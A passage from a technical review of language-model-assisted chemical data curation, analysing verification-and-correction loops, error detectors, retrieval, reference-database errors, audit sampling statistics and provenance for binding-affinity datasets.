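Five rates determine how much such a loop helps:

- e0 is the share of claims that are wrong before correction, and e1 the share afterwards.
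- rd is the detection recall, the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags.
- rp is the repair success, the share of flagged wrong claims that become right.
- φ is the share of correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake.
- ρ is the share of those false alarms in which the new answer is wrong.

A claim can be wrong at the end for two reasons. It may have been wrong at the start and escaped either detection or repair, which happens to a share e0(1 − rd·rp) of all claims. Or it may have been right until a false alarm led the model to change it, which happens to a share (1 − e0)·φ·ρ. Adding the two gives

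e1 = e0(1 − rd·rp) + (1 − e0)·φ·ρ.

For formulas, the initial error rate (e0) was 0.22, the detection rate (rd) was 0.82 and the repair rate (rp) was 0.97. Of 1,000 formulas, 220 would be wrong. The verifier would flag about 180 of them and the model would repair 175, leaving 45 wrong. If false alarms introduce no new errors, the predicted error rate is 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

The agreement is partly luck, because the loop removed more errors than predicted but also added a few that the prediction left out. In 444 combinations of prompt and model with a readable formula both before and after correction, the loop fixed 86 answers and broke 6, so false alarms did some harm. If 22% of the 444 were wrong at first, the loop started with about 97 errors and left 11, and the 6 new ones bring the final rate to 3.8%. One likely reason it removed more errors than predicted is that the corrected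 answers came from separate runs, so a wrong answer could become right without being flagged, whereas the prediction assumes that unflagged claims stay the same.

The formula also implies that the loop can only make a model with no errors worse. On a set of 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were both 100% accurate without the loop, but fell to 97% and 94% respectively with it.

### Why detection was the limit

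The model repaired 80 to 97% of the errors the verifier flagged, whatever the type of claim. Detection varied far more, from 19 to 94%. It was lowest for formation energy, where the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. Better repair wouldn't have helped much there, because by the formula, even perfect repair with 19% detection leaves about 25% of the values wrong. With 82% detection, as for molecular formulas, the rate would have fallen to 11% even if the model repaired only 80% of the flagged errors.

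Qwen3-235B is the extreme case. It got 59% of its formation energies wrong, and the verifier caught none of the 57 errors, so its net gain was only one value.

The verifier misses a claim if it can't parse the text or identify the substance. Only 54% of answers about space groups contained a claim it could parse. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Polat and colleagues tested separately, wrote its formulas with typographic subscripts, as in C₉H₈O₄, but the verifier recognised only ordinary digits. Half of the model's formulas were wrong, and the loop left that rate unchanged because the verifier detected almost none of them.

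Converting subscripts to digits would take one line of code. The researchers froze their program before the test so that they couldn't tune it to the results, but a curation team can change its own. A schema with a separate formula field also avoids most of the problem. If a value is still unreadable, the pipeline should mark it as unchecked, because it would otherwise look like a value that passed.

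Parsing errors can also make correction look more effective than it is. In the first analysis of the physical constants, accuracy seemed to rise from 84% to 99% after a correction prompt. But about 23 of the 29 apparent errors were correct values in scientific notation whose exponents the parser had dropped, and the prompt only led the models to write the same numbers in a plainer format. With a better parser, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after. Affinities are also often written as powers of ten, so a team should read a sample of the "corrected" values before trusting its success rate.

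### A flag without a value rarely helps

Repair was easy in this study because the new prompt contained the answer. To test detection alone, Polat and colleagues added a second detector for formation energies, which flagged a value when eight repeated answers disagreed. Where the program could read the values, detection rose from 19% to about 95%, but the error rate did not fall. The detector provided no reference value, so the model answered again without one, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right afterwards. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values.

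Earlier work on reasoning also found that detection was harder than repair. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) reported that models struggled to find logical mistakes but could often correct them once given the location. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more limits to repair in *Feedback Friction*. They gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with hints from a second model that knew the answer but couldn't reveal it. No model reached the accuracy that full use of the hints would have given. On problems from a mathematics competition, even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on these problems with detailed hints, and 26.7 points lower when told only that its answer was wrong.

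The two results are compatible, because Jiang and colleagues withheld the answer and Polat and colleagues supplied it. Correcting an affinity is closer to the second case. A model can sometimes solve a mathematics problem by reasoning, but it can't work out a Kd it never learned unless it is given the number. If the verifier has no reference value, clearing the field is better than asking the model again, since a second guess may pass the check by chance.

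A model can keep a wrong answer even after a tool reports the error. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from laboratory spectra. A tool reported that the formula of the model's preferred structure didn't match the target. The model still ranked that structure first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the right formula second. This single case doesn't give a failure rate, but a pipeline can prevent the error by having a program reject any structure whose formula doesn't match.

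A program can also write the reference value directly into the record instead of asking the model to answer again. This prevents failed repairs but makes false alarms more dangerous, because the program will always overwrite a correct answer when the reference doesn't fit, while a model may keep it. The record should therefore keep the model's original value beside the replacement.

### Other ways to find the same errors

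Polat and colleagues compared their verifier with three other detectors on the same stored answers. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are real errors. The verifier's recall is higher in this comparison than in the loop, where the model has to output the claim again in readable form.

| Detector | Formula: precision | Formula: recall | Formation energy: precision | Formation energy: recall |
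|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database verifier | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Judge model without tools | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

About half of the verifier's formula flags were false alarms. At the rates in the table, the verifier would flag roughly a quarter of all correct formulas. These false alarms did little harm because the reference formula usually matched the model's.

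Repeated sampling puts the same question to a model eight times and flags the answer if no version makes up more than a quarter of the replies. It caught 86% of the errors on rarer compounds, where the models tended to give a different wrong formula each time. Disagreement is a useful warning for these compounds, but the correct formula is usually not among the eight replies. For formation energies, the correct value often is among them, and choosing the best of eight answers lowered the error rate to 21%, against 24% for the correction loop. For the binding affinity of an obscure compound, the correct value is probably usually missing too, since a model that never saw it can produce it only by chance.

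Semantic entropy uses the same eight answers, but groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. It found slightly more of the wrong formulas than repeated sampling did, but also raised more false alarms. A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five chemistry and general models had average semantic entropies between 1.07 and 1.37, although their hallucination rates differed several-fold.

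The judge model was the most precise detector for formulas but missed 29% of the errors. Judge models seem to be worst at detecting errors in the areas they know least about. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to general questions and had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a corrected and an uncorrected version. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could also fix the error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback to fix the error.

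A judge that receives only a structure may also fail to use what it knows about the compound. Saadi and Wang found that Qwen2-72B could state the medical use of 43.5% of drugs from their names but only 0.9% from their SMILES strings. Giving it both the name and the string closed nearly all of the gap. A program is still needed even if the judge receives the reference. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models have trouble finding the mistake in a solution even when given the correct solution.

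Asking the model to criticise its own answer was the least useful method. It changed the error rates for formulas and space groups by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong, which raised the error rate from 31% to 38%. In a more elaborate version, the model wrote questions about its claims, answered them separately and then revised its answer. This reduced the error rate for formulas only from 21.7% to 18.8%.

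Polat and colleagues estimate that 6,336 answers cost $26 without any check, $46 with the correction loop, $79 with self-critique and $212 with eight samples per question. They give no price for the judge.

The share of claims that pass the verifier can also help a curator decide which answers to review. It predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, with an average gap between predicted and actual accuracy of 9 percentage points, compared with 14 for stated confidence.

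### Looking up every compound in advance

A pipeline can also retrieve the reference for every compound before the model answers, instead of waiting for a failed check. Polat and colleagues conclude that the correction loop is better, because 25% of its formula answers failed, compared with 43% when the prompt already contained the correct facts. Most of the failures in that 43% were due to format. The models often replied in prose, and 65% of the answers without a readable claim contained the correct formula, but the program couldn't link it to the compound.

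In the same study, however, failures were less common when a program looked up every molecule in PubChem by name and put the result in the prompt. Only 0.2% of the readable formulas were wrong and 4.8% of answers had no readable formula, for a total failure rate of about 5%, compared with 25% for the loop. Retrieval also took one model call per question, while the loop averaged 1.75. The loop put 3.2 times fewer reference values into prompts, but that count excludes the database entries it consulted to check the claims. For compounds that a name search can find, looking up every one seems better.

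The method depends on the search finding the right entry. All 141 molecules had a PubChem entry under the name in the prompt, but the search found a formation energy for only 23 of 101 materials. For rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, it returned the symmetry of a different form. The error rate for formation energies stayed near its starting point (34%, against 31%), and more than half of the answers contained no readable value.

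Binding data are more like the crystals than the molecules, because a search for "imatinib, ABL1" returns many rows with different values. But if a program can identify the right row, putting its value in the prompt works very well. When the model was given the correct formation energy and told to restate it, 1.0% of answers failed, compared with 33% for the correction loop.

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval more broadly, using 1,932 chemistry questions, eight models and five retrieved passages per question. Retrieval produced an average relative gain of 17.4%, and OpenAI's o1 improved from 50.0 to 58.1. But the score of ChemLLM, a small model specialised in chemistry, fell by 12.6%.

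The choice of source made a large difference. On tasks about molecules and reactions, passages from patents raised GPT-3.5's score from 29.0 to 56.2, while PubChem entries found with the same search method lowered it slightly, to 27.7. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a loosely related passage is harder to use than an exact database record. Even so, a team should measure the effect of adding reference text for each field rather than assume it will help.

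### Correct values that the verifier flagged

The verifier flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were correct. The Materials Project lists band gaps from a quantum-mechanical calculation that is typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low, whereas the models had given experimental values. When Polat and colleagues accepted values that agreed with either the calculated or the experimental reference, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. A pipeline that overwrote these answers with the database values would have replaced measurements with less accurate calculations.

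Formation energies showed much less of this problem, because calculated and experimental values differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average. When either value was accepted, 9 answers previously marked wrong passed, and 31.3% of answers were still wrong. The reference list of physical constants had an outdated value for one constant that depends on a chosen standard pressure. Models that gave the modern value failed the check, and some then changed their correct answer.

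The same mismatch occurs when a verifier compares a Ki with an IC50, or a value for normal ABL1 with one for a resistant mutant. The program has to select the rows that measure the same thing before it compares numbers. For band gaps there were two references to choose from, but the imatinib rows in BindingDB differ so much that accepting any value near one of them would pass almost any guess.

A reference database can also be incomplete. In *GeneAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 describe what groups of genes have in common and then check its claims against 18 biomedical databases. Reviewers agreed with 122 of 132 verdicts, which supports checking claims this way, though the evidence comes from a different field. But the system sometimes rejected a correct description because its databases didn't cover the subject, and sometimes accepted a wrong one because it had consulted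 an unsuitable database. BindingDB lacks many real measurements, so an affinity missing from it is unconfirmed but not necessarily false.

### Checking the formula but not the answer

Users often need a correct formula only as a step towards another answer. Polat and colleagues therefore set 52 tasks whose answers depended on a fact the verifier could check, such as computing a molar mass from a formula or deciding which of two crystal forms is more stable. The models answered 83% correctly without the loop and 80% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

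Part of the reason is that only 9% of the answers had been wrong because of a wrong formula or energy. The loop fixed 28% of those, since the later arithmetic could still fail, and it made 8% of the correct answers wrong. Of 205 sampled flags, 203 concerned remarks that didn't affect the answer.

The researchers then extended the verifier to check the model's answer. A program computed the molar mass or made the comparison from the verified facts, and supplied its result if the model's answer differed. Accuracy rose to 90%. Nearly all the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 73% to 100%.

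Other evidence suggests that checking a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for checking its answer. Li and colleagues had Chem-R, a chemistry model, work out structures from written descriptions. About 31% of its exactly correct answers came with reasoning that mentioned a functional group the molecule doesn't have. When they replaced a true functional group in the reasoning of several models with a false one, only 1 to 11% of the correct answers changed. A false statement in the reasoning may therefore be harmless when the structure is correct, and error-free reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct structure.

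The equivalent mistake in a binding record would be to treat the row as checked after verifying only the structure, target and formula, none of which shows that the Kd is right. If the dataset also contains a pKd or a selectivity ratio, a program should calculate it from the verified affinity.

### What an affinity check would need

Formulas are easier to check against a database than binding affinities are. Each compound has one formula, a match is exact, and PubChem had all of them, while affinities lack most of these advantages. Because PubChem supplied both the corrections and the answer key, the 4% error rate measures disagreement with PubChem, and a formula changed to match an error in the database would have counted as a successful repair.

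The reference records would first need checking against their sources. *RUBY* (2026), a technical report from the company Genesis Molecular AI, describes an audit of ChEMBL and BindingDB records by AI agents. In one patent, 885 compounds inhibit FLAP, a protein involved in inflammation. BindingDB had assigned their Ki values to flap endonuclease 1, an unrelated enzyme with a similar name, and ChEMBL had imported the error. If a model gave the right target for one of these compounds, a verifier using these records would replace it with the wrong one, and the agreement between the two databases would make the false correction look well supported.

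In another patent, 10 of 15 sampled records showed a chemical intermediate from the synthesis instead of the tested compound. A verifier comparing a correct structure with one of these records would also find a mismatch, and would replace the correct structure with the wrong one.

The program would also need rules for choosing comparable rows. *STORM* (2026), which describes a model for predicting affinities, gives a useful starting point. It keeps only ChEMBL records with a single protein as the target, a clear UniProt match and a confidence score of 9, and it drops those marked as possible duplicates. However, it uses the standard protein sequence even for mutants and excludes values with a ">" sign. A verifier should distinguish mutants from the standard protein, because they can bind a drug much less tightly. It should also keep values with a ">" sign, because they can contradict an exact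 one, as described earlier. Values reported only as limits are common in BindingDB, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery*.

Matching the assay is harder because the details are often missing from the database. The extraction system of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, found assay details for only 74,425 of 113,311 protein–compound pairs from BindingDB, partly because some articles weren't accessible. Those 74,425 pairs are a small part of the database. Adding the assay details to a prediction model lowered its mean squared error from 1.27 to 1.19, so they do carry information.

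Even with good reference rows, differences between laboratories' measurements would limit detection. Suppose a model supplies 1,000 Ki values from memory, 400 of them false, and the database has a comparable row from another laboratory for 30% of the compounds. Suppose the verifier flags differences of more than 1.5 log units. If the model's guesses are about as accurate as Gemini 3 Flash's were on host–guest binding, 63% of the false values would be too close to the reference to be flagged. The verifier would therefore catch about 44 of the 120 false values that have a reference. It would also flag about 9 of the 180 genuine ones, since roughly 5% of pairs of genuine measurements from different laboratories differ by that much.

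If a program replaced every flagged value, 356 false values would remain and 9 genuine ones would be lost, so the error rate would fall only from 40% to 36.5%. The assumptions are rough and probably too favorable, because models make most of their errors on rare compounds, which are also the least likely to have an entry in a reference database.

The check is much stronger when the program compares a value with the document that the record cites, because it doesn't have to allow for differences between laboratories. A value that is off by a factor of two then fails. This check requires a citation and access to the text, which a value that a model generates from memory usually lacks. If the database has no matching row either, the verifier has nothing to compare the value with.

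## Auditing a dataset before and after release

Automatic checks miss some wrong records, and they can't test records that have no matching row in any database. To estimate how many of the remaining records are wrong, a team has to draw a random sample and compare each record in it with its source.

### Drawing and grading the sample

Auditors should draw the sample from the finished dataset, since the checks change the error rate. Graders should not see the model's confidence or any judge model's verdict, because they may look less closely at a record they know has passed. Ideally, they read the value from the paper before they see the record. They count a record as wrong if any field is wrong, and put records whose source they can't open in a separate category. Graders' experience also matters, since in a test that Wood and colleagues describe, experienced curators were better at finding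 flaws in definitions that a model had written.

Suppose the graders find no errors in 300 records. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The graders therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, or 1,000 false records in a dataset of 100,000. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after an error-free sample is 3 divided by the number of records checked. If the graders find six errors in 300, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

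Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 records and finding no errors. Annotators in the BioMiner study needed 196 seconds per record to find an affinity by hand, and at that rate the check would take about 163 hours.

An overall sample contains too few of the records that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records has 9,000 table values for well-known compounds, 700 values for rare compounds and 300 values that someone or something read off a figure. A random sample of 300 would include about nine figure values, and nine correct ones would still allow an error rate of 28% in that group. It is better to sample each group, or stratum, separately. If the graders check 100 records per stratum and find 1, 6 and 15 errors, the overall rate is

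0.90 × 1% + 0.07 × 6% + 0.03 × 15% = 1.8%.

Dividing the 22 errors by 300 would give 7.3%, which is four times too high. The largest stratum still needs the largest sample, because it makes up 90% of the dataset and one error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

Errors also cluster by document. If a model mistakes the unit in a table heading, every row from that table is wrong. A sample of n records with m from each document is worth only about

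n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent records, where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With 15 records from each of 20 documents and a ρ of 0.5, 300 records are worth about 38. Finding no errors would then allow a rate of 8%. One record from each of 300 documents is much more informative, although the graders have to open more papers.

### Errors that a check leaves behind

Suppose 2% of 10,000 records are wrong, and a check has a detection recall of 90% and flags 5% of correct records by mistake.

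| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 27% of the flagged records are wrong, so deleting all 670 would lose 490 good ones. If curators review the flagged records and correct the errors in them, the dataset still has 20 unflagged errors, and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%.

The estimate of 20 remaining errors assumes 90% recall, which a team can test by sampling the unflagged records. A sample of 300 would contain no errors about half the time if recall were 90%, but only about 4% of the time if recall were 50%, when 100 errors would remain. An error-free sample is good evidence that the check catches at least half the errors, but it can't confirm 90% recall. Testing the check on planted errors, such as swapped units, takes less work but probably overstates recall, since fabricated values are usually more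 plausible than planted ones.

### Starling: 6.3 million records from 22.5 million papers

No one can read every record in the largest automatically built datasets. *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system from May 2026 that builds a dataset from a one-sentence request. It searches 22.5 million PubMed papers whose licences allow AI use. GPT-5.4 writes the search filters and the schema, and Gemma 4 31B extracts the records, each with a supporting passage. Each record costs about a tenth of a cent.

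A judge model, Qwen3.5-9B, then grades each record on five points, including whether the paper supports the passage, whether the passage is about the named molecule and whether the main value is right. Starling keeps only the records that pass all five. The main text of the Starling paper lists the accuracy of secondary fields among the five, but the detailed rubric covers only whether the core claim is faithful to the source. Mistakes in secondary fields such as assay conditions may therefore pass, and models get these fields wrong most often when they extract binding data.

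Jones and colleagues had two larger models grade at least 3,000 of the kept records from each of six tasks. A rejection means the record failed on at least one point.

| Task | Records kept | Rejected by Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejected by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from blood into the brain | 304,000 | 4.05% | 5.88% |
| Links between genes and diseases | 3.00 million | 0.88% | 5.70% |
| Lethal dose (LD50) | 91,000 | 3.89% | 5.72% |
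| Oral bioavailability | 163,000 | 0.56% | 5.06% |
| Location of proteins in the cell | 1.79 million | 1.12% | 5.56% |
| Chemical reactions | 916,000 | 4.68% | 7.78% |

None of the tasks concerns binding affinity. Starling also doesn't read figures, and it accepts what papers report at face value.

Six people graded records from two of the tasks, brain passage and lethal dose. For each task, all six graded the same 20 records and each graded five others, for a total of 50 records. The pass rates were 97.3% and 94.0%. These rates probably count individual ratings, since 97.3% of 50 isn't a whole number. Most of those ratings were for the same 20 records. The sample is also small enough that if 3 of 50 records fail, the true failure rate could be between about 1% and 17%.

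### Does Starling beat manual curation?

Jones and colleagues compared Starling with four manually curated datasets that its records could replace, and concluded that the records are at least as accurate and often more so.

| Curated dataset | Property | Curated label wrong | Starling's majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioavailability_Ma | oral bioavailability | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| BBB_Martins | passage into the brain | 16.5% | 1.7% |
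| LD50_Zhu | lethal dose | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| B3DB | passage into the brain | 19.7% | 1.8% |

Some of the curated labels are wrong. BBB_Martins lists levodopa as unable to enter the brain, but doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease because it enters the brain. The dataset has the same error for the anaesthetic thiopental.

But the two error columns aren't directly comparable. The comparison includes only molecules with at least three Starling records, and checks the majority label from those records against a single curated label. A majority vote removes many errors that a user who looks up one row would still encounter, and molecules with several records tend to be well studied. The reviewers looked only at molecules whose labels differed between Starling and the curated dataset, so they missed any that were wrong in both. They also judged these differences by reading the documents that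 Starling had found.

The two models' rejection rates are even weaker evidence. Jones and colleagues trained the small judge model on 3,000 GPT-5.4 verdicts per task and refined it with 1,000 more. When GPT-5.4 grades the records that this judge kept, the result partly measures how well the judge imitates GPT-5.4. An error that GPT-5.4 can't recognise would probably pass both models.

Opus 4.7 didn't teach the judge, but its verdicts differ greatly from GPT-5.4's. Of 3,000 bioavailability records, Opus 4.7 rejected about 17 and GPT-5.4 about 152, so the two disagree on at least 135 or so. Applied to the whole bioavailability dataset, Opus 4.7's rate would put the number of bad records at about 900, and GPT-5.4's at about 8,200. One summary in the paper gives an error range of 0.6 to 4.7%, which matches Opus 4.7's rates and leaves out GPT-5.4's higher ones.

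A rejection rate also isn't an error rate, because a judge misses some errors and rejects some correct records. If e is the true error rate, rd the judge's detection recall and φ its false-alarm rate, then

rejection rate = e·rd + (1 − e)·φ.

Suppose a judge rejects 5% of records and catches 71% of errors, as the judge model did for molecular formulas in the July study. If it never rejected a correct record, the true error rate would be 7%. If it rejected 4% of correct records, the true error rate would be only 1.5%. A team can measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates by having people grade a random sample of the records it accepted and another of those it rejected.

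The comparison is good evidence that some widely used curated datasets contain many errors and that several extractions can expose them. It doesn't establish how often a single Starling record is wrong, and it provides no evidence about affinities.

### How many errors curated affinity data contain

Manually curated affinity data also contain errors, and published estimates of the error rate range widely. PDBbind is a database that links measured affinities to three-dimensional structures. An estimate from around 2005 put its error rate for small molecules bound to proteins at about 1%. *The impact of curation errors in the PDBBind Database on machine learning* (Gans, Miller and colleagues, 2025) checked 262 of its records for pairs of proteins and found that the cited paper did not support the Kd in 51 of them (19%).

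These 51 errors vary in severity. One record gave a Kd of 150 nM instead of 0.15 nM. Another gave the value for a longer version of the protein, but the two values were close, at 1.1 and 1.3 µM. A third gave 800 nM, though the paper also reported a more precise 740 nM. An audit should therefore report the size of errors as well as their number.

Having two people read each paper doesn't prevent all mistakes. *Sunsetting Binding MOAD with its last data update* explains that two scientists independently read each paper for PDBbind and must agree on the value, whereas Binding MOAD used text-mining software and one human check. *ProCarbDB*, which describes a database of proteins that bind carbohydrates, reports that 415 complexes had affinities in both PDBbind and Binding MOAD, and about 9% of the values didn't match. For one complex, the Kd was 0.3 mM in one database and 1 mM in the other. A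 mismatch shows only that the databases differ, not that separate experiments did, since both values may come from the same paper.

The audit of ChEMBL and BindingDB in *RUBY* was much larger. The AI agents first checked the target, assay type and units for each document, and then up to 15 compounds per document, 115,235 in total. To reject a record, an agent had to quote a contradictory passage. A program confirmed that the quotation was in the document, and a second reviewer assessed the decision without seeing the first review. This is a good template for an automatic audit, although the verdicts still come from models, so people need to check a sample of them.

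Of 1.24 million records with usable sources, the audit kept 56% unchanged, marked 4% for correction and removed 39%. The removed records include many correct ones, so the 39% is not an error rate. About 70% of them belonged to groups that the audit dropped entirely because at least a fifth of the sampled compounds had errors. This rule also misses groups with moderate error rates. If 10% of a group's rows are wrong, a sample of 15 will contain fewer than three errors about 82% of the time, and the group will stay.

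The corrections are more informative about the type of error. Of the 52,575 records marked for correction, 31,585 had the wrong target and 17,384 lacked a mutation that the source specified. Only 606 needed a new structure. BindingDB also found that wrong targets were the second most common error in user reports, after thousandfold unit mistakes.

User reports reveal few errors, but most users have no reason to open the original patent. BindingDB receives fewer than ten error reports a year, which is partly why Liu and colleagues consider curation errors uncommon in the database. Yet one patent in the audit had 885 records with the wrong target. For several years, BindingDB also invited authors to check the records from their papers, but almost none replied and the team stopped asking.

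Records can also be correct but incomplete. When Rao and colleagues examined an existing database of molecular glues, 98% of the records they could compare lacked the time at which the laboratory measured the DC50.

### How databases divide the work

Biological databases mostly use models for tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to notice. Wood and colleagues consider selecting papers well suited to automation, because curators can quickly discard an irrelevant one. Recognising genes and proteins is harder, and databases still use species-specific dictionaries to do it. Several databases are testing agents that draft each record and include the supporting text, but they have published no results.

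GOFlowLLM, a published system, processed 6,996 articles on microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes, in 56.7 hours and proposed 1,826 Gene Ontology annotations. Curators who reviewed a sample agreed with the chosen term in 86.7% of cases and found the extracted evidence adequate in 93.3%. These rates make the output useful as a first draft, but if it were released without review, about 240 annotations would have a term that a curator disagrees with.

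ChEMBL uses models to describe assays. *Integrating artificial intelligence and manual curation to enhance bioassay annotations in ChEMBL* (Smit, Adasme and colleagues, 2026) explains which fields come from people and which from software. Curators review the broad type of each assay, and details such as protein variants, cell types and tissues go through semi-manual curation. Fixed rules assign the assay format, such as "cell-based", but 10.7% of assays get only a general label.

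The newer models work on assay descriptions already in the database. One finds the name of the experimental method, with a precision of about 0.93 and a recall of about 0.95, according to ChEMBL. It found a method in 57% of binding and functional assays. Most of the other descriptions probably don't name one, since the model's recall is so high. A second model sorts assays by their aim and assigns a high-confidence category to about 88% of those from the literature. Neither model supplies a compound, a value or a unit, so a mistake may put a measurement in the wrong category but can't create a false measurement.

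ChEMBL also relies increasingly on data deposited directly by the groups that produced them. In version 35, these deposits made up 53% of the activity data, and the other 47% came from publications. An auditor may have no paper to check deposited data against, and would then need the original laboratory file.

A pipeline for binding data can divide the work similarly. Models select papers, propose records and point to the passage supporting each one. Programs convert units and test chemical structures, while curators decide on flagged records and grade the audit sample. If there are too few curators to review everything, they should start with the fields that models get wrong most often, such as the protein form and the assay type.

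### How an error spreads between databases

Because BindingDB, ChEMBL and PubChem exchange data, a false affinity in one can soon appear in the others. According to Liu and colleagues, BindingDB imports suitable data within about a month of each ChEMBL release, and PubChem downloads a copy of BindingDB every month.

The same errors also appear in training sets. *RUBY* compared its audited records with the training data for AQAffinity, another affinity model, and found that about 5% of AQAffinity's data points matched measurements the audit had removed or marked for correction. Some of those measurements are correct but belonged to groups that the audit rejected, so the true share of errors is probably lower.

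Some databases also infer new facts from curated ones. Wood and colleagues report that 1.2 million experimental Gene Ontology annotations support more than a billion inferred ones, or over 800 each on average. One wrong annotation can therefore produce hundreds of wrong inferences about related genes. A false affinity can likewise spread if someone uses it to estimate values for similar compounds.

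Errors are hard to withdraw once others have used the data. Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, compare unlabelled generated data with retracted papers, which continue to spread through chains of citations. Generated data is also far easier to label when a model produces it than to identify later. When the team trained classifiers to tell real data from generated data, balanced accuracy for molecules was 78.8%, where guessing gives 50%. If 200 of 10,000 molecules were generated, a classifier with that accuracy on both kinds would find about 158 of them but also flag about 2,080 real ones.

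### What wrong labels do to a prediction model

Suppose 5% of the pKi values in a dataset are off by three log units, the size of a mix-up between nanomolar and micromolar, and the rest are exact. A model that predicted every true value would still appear to have a root-mean-square error of √(0.05 × 3²) = 0.67 log units.

A few very wrong labels can introduce a root-mean-square error of about 0.67 log units (√0.45), close to the ordinary noise of 0.68 log units in a single IC50 measurement from the literature. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined root-mean-square error is √(0.68² + 0.45), or about 0.96. The mean absolute error rises by at most 0.15 and the median absolute error hardly changes, so comparing the three measures can help a team notice the wrong labels.

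Plausible fabrications do less damage per record than unit errors but are much harder to find. If 5% of the values were guesses as accurate as Gemini 3 Flash's on host–guest binding, with a root-mean-square error of 1.68 log units, they would contribute 0.38 log units of error, compared with 0.67 for unit errors.

To test how errors in PDBbind affect models, Gans and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict protein–protein affinities from structures. Correcting the labels raised the correlation between predicted and measured values by about 8 percentage points. Removing records whose paper gave no Kd for that structure helped most, followed by correcting the units, although only three of the 262 records had wrong units. Since the corrections changed both training and test data, part of the gain may come from more accurate test labels rather than a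 better model. Even with correct labels, the average correlation never exceeded 0.35, so label errors were only one of the problems.

*RUBY* reports better affinity predictions than competing models, but the models also differ in design and in their other training data, so the difference can't be attributed to the audit.

Imperfect records can still be useful for training. Jones and colleagues added Starling's records to a small prediction model's curated training data and tested the model on curated labels. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.692 to 0.779 for oral bioavailability but fell slightly, from 0.916 to 0.909, for passage into the brain. The earlier gain from pre-training on BioMiner's noisy records also supports this. But both sets of records came from papers, and fabricated values may do more harm because they can all share the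 same bias.

Graziani and colleagues trained a model to work out molecular structures from infrared spectra, which show how a molecule absorbs infrared light. As they increased the share of generated spectra in the training data, the model became less accurate. They attribute this to bias in the generated spectra, so better ones might do less harm. The result supports keeping generated affinities separate from measured ones, but the study didn't test binding models, so it doesn't show how large a share of generated data they could be trained on without losing much accuracy.

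### When a hallucinated description helps

False text about a molecule can sometimes improve a prediction. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had language models describe molecules from their SMILES strings. They then added the descriptions, which were often wrong, to prompts asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the molecule inhibits HIV. They tested seven models on five datasets. With descriptions by Llama 3, the average AUC of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.417 to 0.575.

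The improvement started from 0.417, which is worse than guessing. Correct information from PubChem raised the same model to 0.641. In the main results, PubChem text also gave a better average than the hallucinated descriptions for six of the seven models. The exception, Falcon3-Mamba-7B, reached 0.537 with descriptions by GPT-4o and 0.455 with PubChem text. For Llama 3 8B, every kind of description lowered the average score. The measure of hallucination was also rough. Yuan and colleagues compared the descriptions with text from MolT5, which misidentified acetic acid as a ketone in an earlier example, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been correct.

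Even where the effect is real, it doesn't justify storing hallucinated text as data. In this experiment, the description was a temporary input, and the researchers scored the final answer against a measured result, so they could see if the description hurt the prediction. A false functional group or affinity in a database gets no such test, and the next user will take it for a fact. A team that finds generated descriptions useful can keep them in the prediction program without adding them to the record.

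### What a release should carry

A dataset needs a source reference for each value, not just one for the whole dataset. When Jones and colleagues asked other AI research systems for similar datasets, one returned 4,525 bioavailability rows with a PubMed number in every row. The rows used only four different numbers, which belonged to papers describing existing datasets, so a reader couldn't have traced any value to its experiment.

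Each row needs its own provenance, and each important field needs a record of where its value came from. For example, a complete release row for the invented compound 6e, whose paper gave a Ki of 0.035 µM for ABL1, could contain the following.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Record number and release | 004217, release 3 |
| Source | DOI, table heading, row 6e, ABL1 column |
| Value as printed | 0.035 µM |
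| Converted value | 35 nM, with the version of the conversion program |
| Origin of the value | reported measurement, extracted by a model |
| Origin of the structure | systematic name, converted by OPSIN |
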